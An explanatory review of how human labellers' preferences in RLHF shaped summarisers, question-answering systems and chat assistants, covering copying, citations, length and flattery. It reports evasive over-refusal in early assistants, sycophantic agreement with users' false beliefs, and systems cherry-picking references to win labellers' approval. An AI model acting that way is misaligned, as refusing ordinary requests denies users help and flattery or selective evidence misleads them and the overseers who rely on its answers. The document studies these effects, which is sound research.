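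These results support the view that people can prefer copied news for good reasons. They cannot show whether the learned reward would have driven a model to copy, because each system's design determined how much it copied. The researchers also gave the sentence-selecting system a bonus of 0.5 for each of an article's first three sentences that it chose, and they picked the size of the bonus by reading the results.

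### Which change ended the copying?

Two of the changes matter most here, the labelling and the starting point. The table shows what happened on Reddit under each combination.

| | Pretrained start | Supervised start |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 labelling | 71% of sentences copied | 6% of sentences copied |
| 2020 labelling | Not tried | About as much copying as the supervised model |

With the 2019 labelling process, starting from a supervised model removed most whole-sentence copying on Reddit, so better labelling was not necessary to end it there. It is unknown whether better labelling alone would have been enough, because Stiennon and colleagues never trained a policy that started from the pretrained model.

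Better labelling did solve a different problem. In 2019, labellers preferred the policy that copied over the one that reworded in 80% of comparisons, so anyone following their judgements would have kept the copying policy. By 2020, labellers preferred a policy that reworded, and the researchers agreed.

Other changes could also have helped end the copying. The 2020 limit of 48 tokens left little room for whole sentences from a rambling post, whereas the 2019 policy had to write at least 55 tokens. Nearly half of the 2020 comparisons included human-written summaries, so the reward model learned from examples of good rewording. The 2019 reward model was trained only on the language model's attempts, in which rewording usually went wrong.

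A controlled experiment could test the missing combination by using one model size, one set of posts and one length limit, collecting the same number of comparisons under each labelling process, and training several policies from each starting point. A separate group of judges would then rate their summaries. This would be expensive, since the 2020 labels took thousands of hours and a single reinforcement learning run for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. A cheaper test would skip policy training and give both groups of labellers the same pairs, each with one copied and one reworded summary of equal accuracy and length. It would show whether training labellers changes their preference for copying, but not how much of that preference a policy would learn.

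### Asking for a fault or a correction

Ziegler and colleagues also proposed asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary or suggest a correction, instead of choosing among several flawed ones. Two labellers may disagree about which fault is worst, but each is likely to accept that the other has found a real one, so careless work would be easier to spot.

Stiennon and colleagues collected some corrections, but only to test the reward model. Labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other people then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version about 85% of the time, whereas labellers agreed on ordinary comparisons 72% of the time. This supports the proposal, although a deliberate improvement should be easier to recognise than the better of two independent attempts. Length again had an effect, as people preferred 89%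 of the edits that made a summary longer and 76% of those that made it shorter.

Corrections also take work, which may discourage people from reporting faults. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. Half of them, chosen at random, had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did and missed more errors. They also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy was no worse. A summarisation project could avoid this incentive by requiring a written comment on every summary, good or bad.

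In the same experiment, participants were much better at catching errors that were easy to check. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits, which they could find by matching the number to the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Labellers can check a copied sentence by matching it to the source, much as participants matched digits, but checking a reworded sentence is more like applying the rules.

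### Instructions, pay and fatigue

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with a simple driving game that changed people's choices without changing the game's scoring. People compared short clips of a vehicle that gained points by collecting coins and reaching a goal. They could favour the clip with more points or the one with better decisions, and training them in either standard made them follow it closely. Rewording only the question also shifted their choices, but less reliably. When trained people had to apply their training to a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the standards, possibly because the procedure tired them. The experiments did not involve judging text, but they make it plausible that the 2020 instructions and feedback changed what labellers chose as well as how carefully they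 chose.

The evidence on pay is weaker. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of labelling practice, warns that flat rates encourage speed because slow, careful workers earn very little per hour. It recommends hourly rates based on how long the work takes. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they finished among the most accurate 10%, but found no clear effect. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been doing their best.

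Labellers may also become tired or strained during a project. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the mood of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches, where two of the three produced more long runs. This looks like fatigue, but the study did not test this by assigning anyone to work longer or take breaks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, without direct evidence, that strain could carry over when the same workers alternate between reviewing harmful content and comparing ordinary answers.

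Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by repeatedly asking labellers to compare the same supervised model's summaries with the references. The preference rate stayed roughly constant. They usually collected one label per comparison to get as many comparisons as possible, even though the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five judgements per comparison from people with relevant qualifications, and averages the three that agree most. This removes random mistakes, but if most labellers share a habit, the rule discards the judgements of those who don't.

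## Did question-answering systems learn to favour quotation?

Labellers judging a summary have the source text at hand, but those judging an answer to an open question usually don't, and may need a search engine and some expertise to find out whether the answer is true. Designers of question-answering systems therefore began to make the model supply passages from its sources, so that labellers could check the answer against them. If the labellers of 2019 favoured copied summaries because they were quick to check, later labellers might favour copied answers for the same reason.

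A question-answering system could favour quotation in several ways. It could copy a sentence from a web page as its answer, write its own answer and quote the sentence as evidence, or add citations because people tend to choose answers that have them, whether or not they read the sources. Only the first resembles what the 2019 summariser learned. Two prominent early systems, OpenAI's WebGPT and DeepMind's GopherCite, quoted evidence because their designers required it, so labellers' choices cannot explain why the quotations appeared.

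### How WebGPT gathered references

Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, and issued a command such as search, follow a link, scroll or quote. The quote command worked only if the chosen text was on the page, and the browser then saved the passage with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer with numbered citations. The passages were exact copies, but the model did not have to quote them word for word in its answer. The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora so that the model could not copy ready-made answers from those sites.

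Most questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People first used the same browser to answer questions, recording about 6,000 demonstrations that the model learned to imitate. Labellers then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. Although the references let labellers check the answers, each comparison still took about ten minutes, for a total of roughly 3,600 hours.

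Under the full procedure, a labeller rated how trustworthy each reference was, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then chose the better answer. For most of the project, however, only the final choice was required in 90% of comparisons. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Labellers were told to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information, then to whether it addressed the question.

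The criteria did not include originality, although Nakano and colleagues note that people use ELI5 to get original explanations. Labellers therefore had a stated reason to mark down a reworded claim that went beyond its source, but none to mark down a claim for being copied. WebGPT's mistakes would have given them more reason to favour quotation, because its false statements were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining sources, much like those of the 2019 summarisers that reworded their sources.

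Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. The noise formula used on the summarisation labels would give this result if the researchers agreed with each other about 75% of the time, which is plausible, though the paper does not report the rate. There is therefore no sign that labellers shared a habit the researchers lacked. The paper gives no agreement rate for answers without references, so there is no measure of how much the references helped. The five busiest contractors supplied about half of the data, so the habits of one or two people could have affected the data.

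### What people made of WebGPT's answers

The best version had 175 billion parameters and used best-of-64 sampling. People preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

The labellers behind the 56% saw the references and followed the same procedure as those who trained the reward model, so a shared taste for a certain kind of reference could have raised the score, as in the 2019 tests. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers removed all citations and references and hired new labellers, whose brief instructions included checking doubtful claims with a search engine. Visible citations therefore cannot explain the 69%. Other differences might explain it, because WebGPT's style still differed from that of Reddit posts, and many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

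Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages the model to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", even when these do not fairly represent the evidence. The incentive arises because labellers saw the passages that the model had saved and did no research of their own. If one set of passages presents a disputed claim as settled and another includes an objection, the one-sided set makes its answer look better supported, so that answer gets a higher score. Choosing the best of 64 answers gives the system many chances to find such a set.

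The researchers saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions behind a question, which they tested in a small experiment. For each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, they wrote a sceptical question, a neutral one and one that took the belief for granted, such as why the government faked the moon landing. Inaccurate answers tended to be more common when the question took the belief for granted, but the researchers call the evidence only suggestive because they used just 60 questions. WebGPT refuted the beliefs more often than it affirmed them, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this. Every version they tested used a reward model, so the experiment cannot show whether labellers' choices caused the inaccuracies.

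### GopherCite's exact quotations

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, which DeepMind built from its 280-billion-parameter language model Gopher. GopherCite passed each question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a page title and a single quotation. In probabilities,

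P(answer, quote) = P(answer) × P(quote | answer)

with everything conditional on the question and the pages. The model thus settled on an answer before it chose the evidence.

Special markers separated the parts of each response. Once the model opened a quotation, the sampling program allowed only tokens that continued a passage in the retrieved pages. The model could join separate fragments but could not change their wording. The program allowed any token in the answer itself.

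Labellers saw two responses to a question and marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply, and whether its quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. If only one response passed both tests, they were to prefer it. Otherwise they used their own judgement, guided by advice such as "answers which make you read less are better". They also had to justify every choice in at least seven words.

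To find labellers, the researchers asked 100 people to judge 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. They kept the 24 people who agreed with them at least 85% of the time, and repeated the process until they had 113 labellers. A test of 20 comparisons is noisy. Someone whose true rate of agreement was 75% would reach the threshold on any one measure about 23% of the time, although candidates had to reach it on all three: plausibility, support and preference. This selection also favours people who share the researchers' habits.

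Labellers judged 27,425 of the 33,242 pairs used to train the reward model. The researchers built the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia. Like the labellers, the reward model received the quotation without the rest of the page, so it could not lower a quotation's score for leaving out an important qualification that came a few lines later.

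The next table shows how often a majority of labellers judged a response both plausible and supported. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries that mostly have short factual answers. The tests used 115 of its questions and 121 from ELI5, so each figure has a margin of error of about six to eight percentage points at 90% confidence.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
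| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answer with human-chosen evidence | 83.5% | not available |

The first row shows the system without a reward model. The best results with a reward model were about 30 points higher on both sets of questions. The labellers who judged the Natural Questions answers came from the same pool that supplied the training data, while those who judged the ELI5 answers were new. The gain therefore did not depend on the original group's tastes, although both groups applied the same two tests.

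GopherCite could also decline to answer when the reward model's score was low. When it attempted only 70% of questions, its success rate rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5.

### Did labellers prefer copied answers?

Stiennon and colleagues counted how often labellers chose the summary that copied more. Neither question-answering paper made the same count for answers, but both contain evidence on whether labellers preferred extractive ones.

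Labellers did not accept a quotation just because it was exact. Menick and colleagues kept the human answer to each Natural Questions item and changed only the Wikipedia text quoted beside it. Labellers found the response plausible and supported 3.5% of the time when the text was a random sentence and 19.1% when it was the opening sentence. The rate rose to 51.3% for the sentence whose vocabulary was most similar to that of the question and answer, and to 83.5% for a passage that a person had picked. Opening sentences had done far better in summarisation, where lead-3 beat human-written news summaries, but a question makes it easier to see that a passage is irrelevant.

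Labellers did not always prefer answers with quotations. Menick and colleagues merged each GopherCite answer and its quotations into a single text and compared these texts with popular Reddit answers that contained links. Labellers preferred GopherCite's text 42.9% of the time. The researchers had filtered the Reddit answers for length, but the Reddit answers were still longer on average than GopherCite's answers without the quotations.

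GopherCite's answers still copied a good deal from the quotations they cited. The paper prints its responses to seven randomly chosen ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") questions, and every answer repeats at least six consecutive words from the quotation beside it. Asked why the water in a toilet bowl moves on windy days, GopherCite copied a long explanation about a "road draft tube" and the lip of a "p-trap". Labellers rated this answer plausible and supported, though it was too technical for most young children to follow.

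The copying may have begun before any labeller made a choice. The team generated its first responses by prompting Gopher with a few worked examples. In two of the four ELI5 examples, the answer repeats eleven or more consecutive words from the page. A program then found the passage that best matched each new answer, and labellers decided which responses were good enough for supervised training. Answers that kept the page's wording would have been easier to match with a supporting passage, so the matching probably favoured copying too.

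The choice of questions also favoured quotation. Menick and colleagues ran their cycle of labelling and training four times on short, extractive questions before running it twice on ELI5. About four-fifths of the pairs that labellers judged came from the short-answer datasets, where the right answer is often a single name that appears on the page. Labellers who preferred a copied name in those cases were choosing a correct answer, which is not evidence that they liked copied prose. The team tried to counter this bias towards quotation. They added the FEVER pairs partly as examples of answering without extraction, and used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions during reinforcement learning.

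The WebGPT paper includes one randomly chosen example, a question about why some words are considered bad. One sentence of the model's answer follows its source almost word for word. But the human demonstrator who answered the same question also copied a twelve-word sentence exactly, so the model could have learned to copy by imitating demonstrations, without any influence from the reward model.

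Task design and training examples are therefore enough to explain the copying seen in both papers. Labellers may have added to it, because a copied answer almost automatically passes a check that its source supports it, while a reworded one may fail. Nakano and colleagues released 19,578 of their comparisons with the answers, quotations and labellers' choices, so researchers could test whether labellers favoured copying without collecting new labels.

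### Supported answers that are false

A passage can support a wrong answer. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Menick and colleagues had labellers judge GopherCite's responses to these questions for plausibility and support, as usual. In a separate test, labellers saw only the answer, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was true and whether it was informative.

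| | Plausible and supported | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a simple prompt | not applicable | 31.0% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 22.2% |

GopherCite gave fewer true answers than Gopher, mainly because it almost never avoided a question. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. These replies accounted for about 10 percentage points of Gopher's rate of true answers and almost none of GopherCite's. Among informative answers, quotation made no real difference to how often they were true.

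When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Labellers marked both answers as supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true, but the instructions had not covered slogans or fiction.

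The quotation format made true answers harder to give. Few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a system that must quote something has little to support the true answer. GopherCite could find a page and answer correctly when someone had debunked the myth in print, as with the idea that people use a tenth of their brains. Menick and colleagues conclude that requiring a quotation encouraged wrong interpretations of the labelling instructions.

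WebGPT did better on the same set of questions, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to its use of reliable sources, which came from Bing's filtering and from instructions telling people to consider whether a source was trustworthy. GopherCite's designers did not try to filter out unreliable pages. The systems also differed in how they searched and how long their answers were, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of source quality. WebGPT still sometimes relied on unreliable pages, and once answered that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

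### Do citations win votes?

By 2025, many chatbots searched the web and cited what they found, and researchers could study people's choices between such answers on a large scale. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from members of the public, who asked their own questions and compared the answers of two unnamed systems. To measure the pull of citations, they added a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

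log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ · d

Here s is each system's general strength, d is the standardised difference in the number of citations, and γ is the weight, estimated at 0.209. Between two equally strong systems, an answer one standardised unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time.

The researchers then had a language model check about 800 conversations to see whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Many of the irrelevant citations led to pages that covered a related subject or said something slightly different from the answer, so a user would have had to read closely to notice the mismatch.

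These are correlations, and systems that search more widely also cite more sources, so users may have been rewarding the extra information. In a separate test, the researchers switched off inline citations and had users of a general chat site compare the same Gemini model with and without web search. The version with search won 143 votes and the one without won 156, with 245 ties. People still favoured search for factual questions, so at least part of its appeal came from the content of the answers.

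Experts seem harder to impress. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, compare long answers to scientific questions. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved papers. When a second expert judged the same pair, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. The table gives the weights from both projects. The figures in brackets are how often an answer one unit ahead would win if the two systems were equally strong.

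| Feature of the answer | Public users, Search Arena | Researchers, SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 (55%) | 0.039 (51%) |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 (57%) | 0.155 (54%) |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 (57%) | −0.154 (46%) |
| Greater length | 0.334 (58%) | 0.141 (54%) |

SciArena's figure for irrelevant citations also includes contradictory ones. Expertise could explain the difference, but so could the experts' hour of training or SciArena's removal of much of the formatting that can sway votes.

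This difference would have a large effect in training if a reward model learned these weights exactly and researchers trained a policy against it with β at 0.1. By the same arithmetic as for copied summaries, the public's votes would multiply the odds of an answer with one more unit of irrelevant citations by exp(0.273/0.1), or about 15, and the experts' votes by exp(−0.154/0.1), or about 0.2.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity by entropy,

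D = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that goes to each source. Four citations to four different papers have a diversity of 2, and so do eight citations split evenly among the same four papers. Eight citations to one paper have a diversity of 0.

With length, content and other factors held constant, an answer one standard deviation ahead in diversity of sources was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win, while one equally far ahead in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. SciArena's small positive weight probably combined these effects, because answers with more citations usually cite more sources. The experts apparently liked a range of evidence but disliked repeated references to the same evidence.

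A second dataset, ResearchQA, showed the same pattern in 169 comparisons by people with doctoral-level expertise. These experts also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. Length had a larger effect, favouring the longer answer by 21 points. Hou and colleagues caution that their results, too, are correlations.

They also asked four language models to judge the same pairs, since developers often use them in place of labellers. None of the models could open the sources. On SciArena, all four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the experts did, and on ResearchQA none showed the experts' strong dislike of mismatched ones. Models also differ from people about where citations belong. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports that people picked sentences marked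 "Citation needed" on Wikipedia 58.7% of the time, while all but one of the models tested picked them substantially more often. The models probably learned this from Wikipedia's text, which would mean that a preference for citations can come from pretraining as well as from preference data.

In Hou and colleagues' experiments, all four judges were less likely to choose a response when the researchers shuffled the words in the titles in its reference list or changed the years. Wrong years in the past reduced the response's chances more than years in the future, even though the future years were plainly impossible.

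## Which labeller habits reached dialogue systems, and can they be corrected?

A chat assistant has to handle almost any request, so its labellers judge tone, caution and honesty as well as whether an answer fulfils the request. InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and DeepMind's Sparrow, all from 2022, learned from such judgements. The three teams instructed their labellers very differently, and each found side effects that it traced at least partly to how it collected its data.

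### Labelling for the first assistants

To choose labellers for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had applicants rank outputs and flag sensitive text, and looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers on both tasks. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

While labelling the training data, InstructGPT's labellers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final tests, so the reward model had learned a different standard from the one used to test the policy. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who took no screening test and contributed no training data, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did.

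The researchers also checked whether reward models had learned the tastes of particular people. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers in the group left out with 69.6% accuracy. Individual tastes therefore made little difference, but this check cannot detect a habit that all five groups shared.

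Hedging may have been a labeller habit that reached InstructGPT. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that it could not predict the result accurately, then listed several possibilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that the hedging came from instructions telling labellers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty. If so, the labellers were following instructions, and more careful labelling might have made the hedging worse. InstructGPT also accepted false premises, as when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The paper attributes this to a shortage of such questions in the training data.

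*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a much looser approach at Anthropic. Labellers chatted with 52-billion-parameter models and chose between two replies at each turn. In about 118,000 comparisons they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In about 44,000 they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let labellers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, though they pointed out that "lying isn't helpful". They selected labellers for the quality of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges, and only afterwards measured how often labellers agreed with researchers, which was about 63% of the time.

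Some of this disagreement between labellers and researchers was probably noise, because the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. But the labellers also shared at least one habit of often preferring replies with broken web links, which they could have detected by clicking them.

The best-known side effect was evasiveness. Many of the early policies overreacted to even slightly sensitive messages, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues blamed the task design. Labellers had picked the more harmful reply, so the comparisons showed the model what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. Flat refusals scored very well and were easy to learn, while helpfulness took longer. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

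The researchers recommended that future labellers choose the best reply. In early trials, however, some labellers had found it confusing to provoke a model while choosing its least harmful answer. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained its initial assistant on human comparisons for helpfulness alone and used feedback from an AI model for harmlessness.

DeepMind gave its labellers narrower questions. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, labellers chose the best of several replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and recorded whether they succeeded.

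To find out whether narrow questions improved the labels, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had two other people check each one against every rule. Agreement, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken a general rule against harm. The specific labels also produced a better classifier. Given each rule separately, it ranked a random violation above a random acceptable conversation 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier that predicted only whether a conversation was unsafe. With half the data, the classifier given the rules still reached 81%.

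Training Sparrow on preferences alone made its replies more popular but made it break more rules. Many of the labellers who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. Adding rule scores to the reward and hostile conversations to the training reduced the violations. When people tried to make the final version break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of attempts.

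However, a rule about single statements did not prevent bias across many answers. Glaese and colleagues asked ambiguous questions about social groups and scored the answers from −1 (always against the stereotype) to 1 (always in line with it). Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.10, apparently because the policy answered "I don't know" less often.

### Length

Labellers tend to choose longer answers. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues drew attention to this in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Length correlated with labellers' choices in preference datasets. Reward models learned this correlation, and policies trained on the reward models' scores became wordier.

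The preference for longer answers is partly reasonable, since a longer answer, like a longer summary, can cover more. But a reward model trained on this preference may also reward padding. As precautions, InstructGPT's instructions for the final tests counted rambling and repetition against an answer, and Sparrow's reward included a programmed term for conciseness.

These precautions did not end the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The correlation between an answer's score and its length averaged 0.32 in absolute value.

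### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. It drew wide attention in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found it in five assistants. The paper also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

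Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes a reward model favour agreement. Only mixed pairs matter, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing answers says nothing about whether agreement is better than correction. If P is the probability that labellers pick the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the quantity that decides the matter is

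B = average of log( P / (1 − P) )

taken over mixed pairs drawn from the starting model's answers. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits labellers' choices exactly, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score if B is positive and a lower one if B is negative. Under light training, this also determines whether the policy agrees more or less than before. Under heavier training, the highest scores on each side count for more than the averages.

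A majority for agreeing answers is not enough to make B positive. Suppose the starting model produces one agreeing answer and ten different corrections, all equally likely. Labellers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine of the corrections, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The agreeing answer wins 54% of the time overall, yet

B = (9 × 0.405 − 4.595) / 10 ≈ −0.09

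so the reward model favours correction on average. A starting model that sometimes writes an excellent correction can therefore offset labellers' mild taste for agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced more agreement on those questions and less on the rest. These results come from reward models' scores, so they do not show that labellers were responsible.

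*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human choices: Anthropic's comparisons, public votes on the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by labellers in five countries. A language model placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit endorsement of the user's claim. Its judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of test examples. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the winning answer agreed with the user more than, as much as, or less than the losing one.

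| Dataset | More | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

The differences were larger for some kinds of claim. When a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in Anthropic's data, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable answer won more often, by 2 points. For correct factual claims, where agreement is appropriate, the more agreeable answer led by about 14 points in the first two datasets and 4 in Community Alignment.

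The two 2026 papers disagree about how far labellers are to blame for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues treat it as a feature of people's preferences that the reward model learns correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that their own results weaken this explanation, because the preference is small and often appears when the user's claim is correct.

The small size of the preference is a weak objection, because by the arithmetic for copied summaries, a 59% preference would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer about 35 times at a β of 0.1, if the answers differed in nothing else. Their other argument is better, since a preference for confirming correct claims is harmless unless the reward model extends it to false ones. The Chatbot Arena result on moral and personal questions still supports Shapira and colleagues, while Community Alignment suggests that some groups of labellers do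 not teach the habit. Neither paper tested this directly by training policies on data with and without the preference.

Some of the variation may depend on who writes the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement most when they label answers to their own prompts, because they may share any mistake in the question. Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's labellers both labelled answers to their own prompts. Researchers could test the conjecture by comparing how prompt writers and a separate group label the same answers.

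Agreement can also rise without new training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph description of the user directly before a question. Across 14 models, this raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points.

### What reward models add to labellers' preferences

In ordinary comparisons, a longer or more technical answer may also be a better one, so labellers' choices alone cannot show which quality they valued. To separate these, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used matched pairs to study length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

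For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each, increasing that feature while keeping everything else the same. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature again. They paired the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the preferences of four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

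The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Some conflict is unavoidable because the majority can be wrong. If each person picks the better version 75% of the time, a majority of three errs about 16% of the time, and even a perfect model would conflict with it that often. Counting a human tie as a preference for the plainer version may also have raised the figure slightly. Because the versions in a pair were supposed to have the same substance, the 39.4% is a poor estimate of how often models and people disagree on ordinary answers.

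The reward models largely reproduced people's preference for lists. In 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, labellers chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers used one. The reward models favoured the list more often, in 89.5% of matched pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority on only about 13%, which is no more than noisy judgements could produce.

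Most of the preference for jargon arose in the reward models rather than from the labellers. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. In the matched pairs, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time for both jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. A likely reason for the jargon preference is that experts tend to use technical terms. Labellers may have chosen an expert's answer because it was right, while the reward model learned to score the terms highly.

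People and reward models each chose the flattering version about half the time, but they disagreed with each other on 40.6% of pairs. The commercial models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing labellers with these judges would probably have increased the bias towards flattery.

### Balancing the data

Researchers can counteract a reward model's bias toward jargon by adding comparisons in which the answer with jargon is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preferences, so they needed no new human judgements. Further training on these pairs reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, though unevenly, and barely changed scores on RewardBench.

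| Feature | Change in conflicts with the human majority |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| List formatting | +4.7 points |

The method helped most where the reward model favoured a feature that people did not. It did harm where people and the reward model already chose the feature about equally often, because every added pair trained the reward model to penalise the feature. Lists, for example, are often useful, and people had liked them. Balancing therefore works better when researchers first measure what people prefer and then add only enough pairs to match it.

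Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a finer version for sycophancy that balances agreement separately for correct and mistaken claims, so that the reward model could still learn to confirm what is true. They did not train a model this way.

### Rewards based on rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or language model uses to grade an answer. Sparrow's rules, an early example, improved both agreement between labellers and the accuracy of the classifier. But a rubric can also introduce bias.

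Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because rubrics for them seemed likely to reward agreement. A language model wrote a rubric for each value without any mention of sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric favoured answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric discouraged corrections even of factual mistakes. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model with its rubric and another with a rubric for the opposite value.

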